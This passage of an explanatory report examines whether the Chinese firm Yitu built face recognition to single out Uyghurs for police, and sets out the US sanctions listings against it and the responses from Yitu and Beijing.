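One correct alarm in three is a better result than it sounds, because very few passengers are wanted. Suppose a million people pass through a station, 100 of them are on the watchlist, and the software catches 90. For one alarm in three to be right, it can raise only 180 false alarms, or about one for every 5,600 passengers. With a false positive identification rate of 0.001, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 12 would be right. If only ten of the million passengers were wanted and the software still caught 90% of them, then even with only 180 false alarms, one alarm in 21 would be right.

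If one alarm in three is correct, the system flags two innocent people for every wanted person. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether officers respond by checking identity cards, which delays people, or by arresting them.

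## The Xinjiang evidence and the US sanctions

In April 2019 the New York Times named Yitu as one of the companies behind face recognition that picks out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whose homeland is Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. This kind of face recognition harms people even when it works, because it singles them out by ethnicity. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the authorities in Xinjiang have, by some estimates, detained between 1 million and 1.8 million Uyghurs and members of other minorities since 2017.

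### What the New York Times found

Paul Mozur's article, *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans*, described software that classifies people as Uyghur or not by their faces and records where they go. Police in one central Chinese city had run this check on residents 500,000 times in a month. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) noted that the article also reported the practice in Hangzhou and Wenzhou, wealthy cities thousands of kilometres from Xinjiang.

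Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such software since 2018, according to procurement documents cited in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). Police in Shaanxi province wanted cameras that could classify faces as "Uyghur/non-Uyghur". Mozur wrote on Twitter that face recognition was also used to screen for drug users, people with mental illness and petitioners, who bring complaints to the government. Police in Qingdao had already used Yitu's software to flag drug users at the beer festival.

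The newspaper identified Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and the camera maker Hikvision as developers of the technology, according to IPVM, an American research and media organisation that covers the surveillance industry. IPVM's summary does not link Yitu to a particular city or contract. Yitu did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

Detecting ethnicity is a different task from the face search that Dragonfly Eye performs. An ethnicity detector sorts a face into a class, such as Uyghur or not Uyghur, without identifying the person or needing a gallery. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report for an unofficial inquiry in London, explains that developers would need thousands of Uyghur faces, selected by hand, to build such a detector. A company that sells face search would therefore have to develop ethnicity detection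 separately. Yitu's results in NIST's tests don't show how well it could detect ethnicity.

Such software may work badly. IPVM found a draft government guideline from 2017 with an accuracy standard of only 70%. Suppose a system screens 500,000 faces, one in a thousand of them Uyghur, and is right 70% of the time for Uyghurs and everyone else. It would correctly flag 350 Uyghur faces and wrongly flag nearly 150,000 others, so only about one flag in 430 would be right. Police couldn't stop that many people, but they could store the flags and search them later, which is the use the New York Times described.

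### The Entity List rule of October 2019

The US Commerce Department put Yitu on its Entity List on 9 October 2019. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled items to anyone on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) explains 28 additions. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus below it and a police college. The other eight were companies, including Yitu, Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime.

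A committee of officials from several departments makes these decisions by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than proof of a crime. The rule was exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment first, so the companies had no formal opportunity to respond to a draft.

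The committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. It described all 28 organizations as implicated in abuses during China's campaign of mass detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. "Enabling" could mean selling cameras to a camp, writing an algorithm or maintaining a database, but the committee did not specify what Yitu had done. The published rule does not mention Dragonfly Eye or any Yitu contract.

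The rule lists addresses in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin, along with addresses elsewhere. It lists only a Shanghai office for Yitu, and no Xinjiang address for Megvii, SenseTime or iFlytek. This suggests that the committee did not know of a Yitu office in the region, or did not think one worth listing. It is weak evidence about sales, because a software company can supply a distant police force through a reseller.

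The licence requirement applies to goods, software and technology under US export control when a listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. This is narrower than some press reports implied. Caixin's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019) reported that US companies would need approval for "any kind of business" with the 28. For most items the bureau presumes it will refuse the licence, but it considers a few categories case by case, including some medical and consumer products that protect against chemical or biological agents.

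The rule did not require any police force to stop using Dragonfly Eye. Shanghai's police were not among the 28, so under this rule an American supplier could sell them a server as long as neither Yitu nor another listed party was involved. The supplier would have needed a licence to sell the same server to Xinjiang's police. Other US export controls might have applied to either sale.

### What the Treasury added in 2021

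In December 2021 the US Treasury put Yitu and seven other companies on its Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on this list. Treasury listed Yitu Limited, which owns or controls the Shanghai company, and accused Yitu of having "been involved in developing facial recognition technology that looks exclusively for Uyghurs". This accusation is far more specific than anything in the Commerce Department's rule.

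However, the wording had already appeared in the New York Times, which wrote, as Healy quotes it, that the technology "looks exclusively for Uyghurs based on their appearance". The Treasury's next phrase, about China's "rapidly expanding networks of surveillance cameras", also appears in the newspaper's report. Treasury officials most likely took the description from the article or from someone who had copied it. They may have had other, unpublished evidence, but the press release cites none. The listing shows that the US government found the allegation credible enough to act on, but it shouldn't count as a second independent source.

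The Treasury was more specific about other companies on the same day. It wrote that the drone maker DJI had supplied the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, and that Leon Technology had helped build the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system that flags people in Xinjiang as potential threats. A subsidiary of Netposa at one point tracked over 2.5 million people in the region. The entries for Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk list no customer or project in Xinjiang. The Treasury's general statement that all eight companies "actively support" the surveillance of minorities, particularly in Xinjiang, therefore goes beyond the details it gave about Yitu.

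The Treasury also wrote that Yitu had opened an overseas office to sell surveillance technology to foreign police. This is consistent with Yitu's Singapore office and Malaysian customer, but is unrelated to Xinjiang.

### From ethnic recognition to Dragonfly Eye in Xinjiang

These sources together support the claim that police in Xinjiang used Dragonfly Eye to find Uyghurs only if Yitu developed ethnic recognition, the function was part of Dragonfly Eye, and police in Xinjiang had the product.

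The main evidence that Yitu developed ethnic recognition is reporting by the New York Times. The claim is credible, because the newspaper had procurement documents and spoke to people who knew the systems. But much more is public about several of Yitu's rivals. Healy describes a Huawei test report in which Megvii's "Uyghur alarm" passed, a Dahua software kit with a Uyghur setting, and patent applications from SenseTime and others. Healy's report covers about a dozen companies and does not mention Yitu. That isn't strong evidence in Yitu's favour, because the report also omits CloudWalk, which the Treasury accused of developing software to track Uyghurs and Tibetans. IPVM found many of its documents on companies' own websites, so a company that published less would be harder to catch.

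The most suggestive material about Yitu since then is a 2019 advertisement that Dell posted on the Chinese app WeChat. Dell said it had teamed up with Yitu to sell police a "military-grade" laptop with "all-race recognition", according to the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (September 2025). The AP took this as an example of Dell addressing race in its marketing. The phrase could mean that the software identifies a person's race, or that it recognises faces of every race. In its 2017 specification for Dragonfly Eye, Yitu promised coverage of all ethnic groups, which sounds like the second meaning, and Dell may have been repeating that selling point. Without the original Chinese wording, the advertisement isn't enough to establish whether Yitu sold ethnic recognition.

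It is harder to judge whether Dragonfly Eye could recognize ethnicity. Yitu had a commercial reason to include the function. Healy cites a national police standard from 2017 that called for face recognition systems to detect "ethnicity", and a supplier of such standards advised treating "recommended" features as mandatory. Yitu had police customers in most provinces and would not have wanted to lose tenders over a missing feature. This makes it plausible that Yitu offered ethnic recognition to the police, perhaps within Dragonfly Eye, but it does not establish that the product had the function.

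In November 2019 IPVM listed 12 government projects that required Uyghur recognition. All were outside Xinjiang, and the tender documents did not make clear who supplied the software. One was a security system for a paramilitary police unit in Qingdao, where police had used Yitu's software to monitor the beer festival two years earlier. That earlier work does not show that Yitu supplied the new system, because the buyer was a different force and any of Yitu's rivals could have won the contract.

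Yitu's customer figures give some reason to suspect that it sold to Xinjiang's police. If 20 of the 31 provincial police departments had its software, and each was equally likely to buy, the chance that Xinjiang's was among them would be about 65%. The higher figure of "over 30" would include all 31, but that figure is doubtful. Xinjiang was also not a typical buyer. It was spending heavily on surveillance, which would attract suppliers, but much of the money went to Yitu's competitors.

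Contracts directly link those competitors to surveillance in Xinjiang. Hikvision won a $46 million project in Moyu County that called for face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. Its $53 million project in Pishan County included surveillance for a re-education centre. Dahua's largest contract, in Yarkant County, was worth $686 million, or about $807 per resident. Healy reports nothing similar for Yitu. The Associated Press had tens of thousands of leaked emails and thousands of procurement records, but its summary of findings mentions Yitu only in connection with the Dell laptop. Yitu's software could still have reached Xinjiang inside another company's system. Huawei, for example, built it into its own police products.

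Police could use Dragonfly Eye against Uyghurs without ethnic recognition. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so an officer who found a match in the national photographs could then find out the person's ethnicity. Police could also put photographs of particular Uyghurs on a watchlist, as Qingdao's police did with people who had criminal records. So even if Yitu never built an ethnicity detector and the specific charge against it was wrong, Dragonfly Eye could still have played a part in the repression.

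Yitu probably worked on ethnic recognition, but the evidence does not show whether Xinjiang's police used Dragonfly Eye. A published contract, a product manual or a file from one of the region's police bureaus could change that.

### What Yitu and Beijing replied

Yitu was "strongly opposed" to its addition to the Entity List, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech champions denounce US blacklisting*. It added that it had aimed since its founding to build "a safer, healthier and more convenient world". It told Caixin that it would "remain in communication with the U.S. government". Neither reply addressed whether Yitu had developed software to recognise Uyghurs or sold anything to Xinjiang's police. Megvii went further and complained that the US had targeted it "without any evidence".

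The Chinese government denied the abuses. Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the US accusations "nonsense" and an excuse to interfere in China's domestic politics, Caixin reported. The state broadcaster CGTN quoted the ministry's defence of "legitimate action against terrorism" in *China refutes U.S. entities blacklist over so-called abuse in Xinjiang* (2019). The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press in 2025 that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnicity.

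That last denial is hard to reconcile with a Treasury finding that DJI's drones helped the Xinjiang police watch Uyghurs, but the Treasury is a party to the dispute. The tenders are harder for Beijing to dismiss because they come from Chinese public bodies. They show that officials elsewhere in China asked for software to pick out Uyghurs, though they don't prove what happened in Xinjiang.

### Yitu after 2019

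The Entity List did not stop Chinese customers from buying Yitu's software, including Shanghai's municipal authorities, who had reached a deal with the company as part of a campaign for more AI projects in the city, according to Biometric Update. The listing put Yitu's American business ties at greater risk. US technology sales to China's surveillance industry slowed from 2019, according to Fortune (2025), which carried the main Associated Press investigation.

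Yitu applied to list its shares on Shanghai's new technology exchange in November 2020 and withdrew in mid-2021. The Treasury didn't ban Americans from trading its securities until December 2021, so the ban can't have caused the withdrawal. The Entity List may have put off investors by making it harder for Yitu to buy US components, but companies drop listings for many reasons. Yitu had no listed shares when the Treasury's ban came, so the ban mostly affected its chances of raising money from Americans through a future listing.

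The Pentagon added Yitu to a third list in early 2024, as Biometric Update's *Megvii, Yitu among companies slapped with fresh U.S. sanctions* reported. This is the Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Star's *US deems more Chinese tech companies ‘military’ and a national security risk* (2024) explains the label as a claim of ties to the Chinese military, so the listing adds no evidence about Uyghurs.

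| US list | Yitu added | Stated ground | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, Commerce Department | October 2019 | Enabling abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | Exporters need a licence for US-controlled items, with a presumption of denial for most |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list, Treasury | December 2021 | Involvement in developing face recognition that looks for Uyghurs | Americans may not trade its publicly traded securities |
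| Section 1260H list, Pentagon | Early 2024 | Ties to the Chinese military | The Defense Department may not contract directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026 |

The Pentagon's list carries no immediate sanctions, and its ban on indirect contracts starts a year after its ban on direct ones, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*. A Shanghai company that sells to Chinese police has little to lose from either ban. The list probably does more harm to the company's reputation with foreign customers and partners.

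None of the three listings freezes Yitu's assets. According to SpyLedger's undated online profile, *Yitu Technology*, some press accounts in 2024 confused the Treasury's securities ban with its SDN List, which blocks assets and forbids most dealings. The profile treats the Commerce and Treasury listings as still in force. Companies rarely leave the Entity List quickly, partly because the committee can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

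Yitu's place on the Pentagon's list is less certain. The June 2026 update added 65 entities and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), so the reports from 2024 can't show whether Yitu is still listed. Anyone planning to do business with Yitu should check the current notice from the U.S. Department of Defense (2026) and the Commerce and Treasury lists on the same day.
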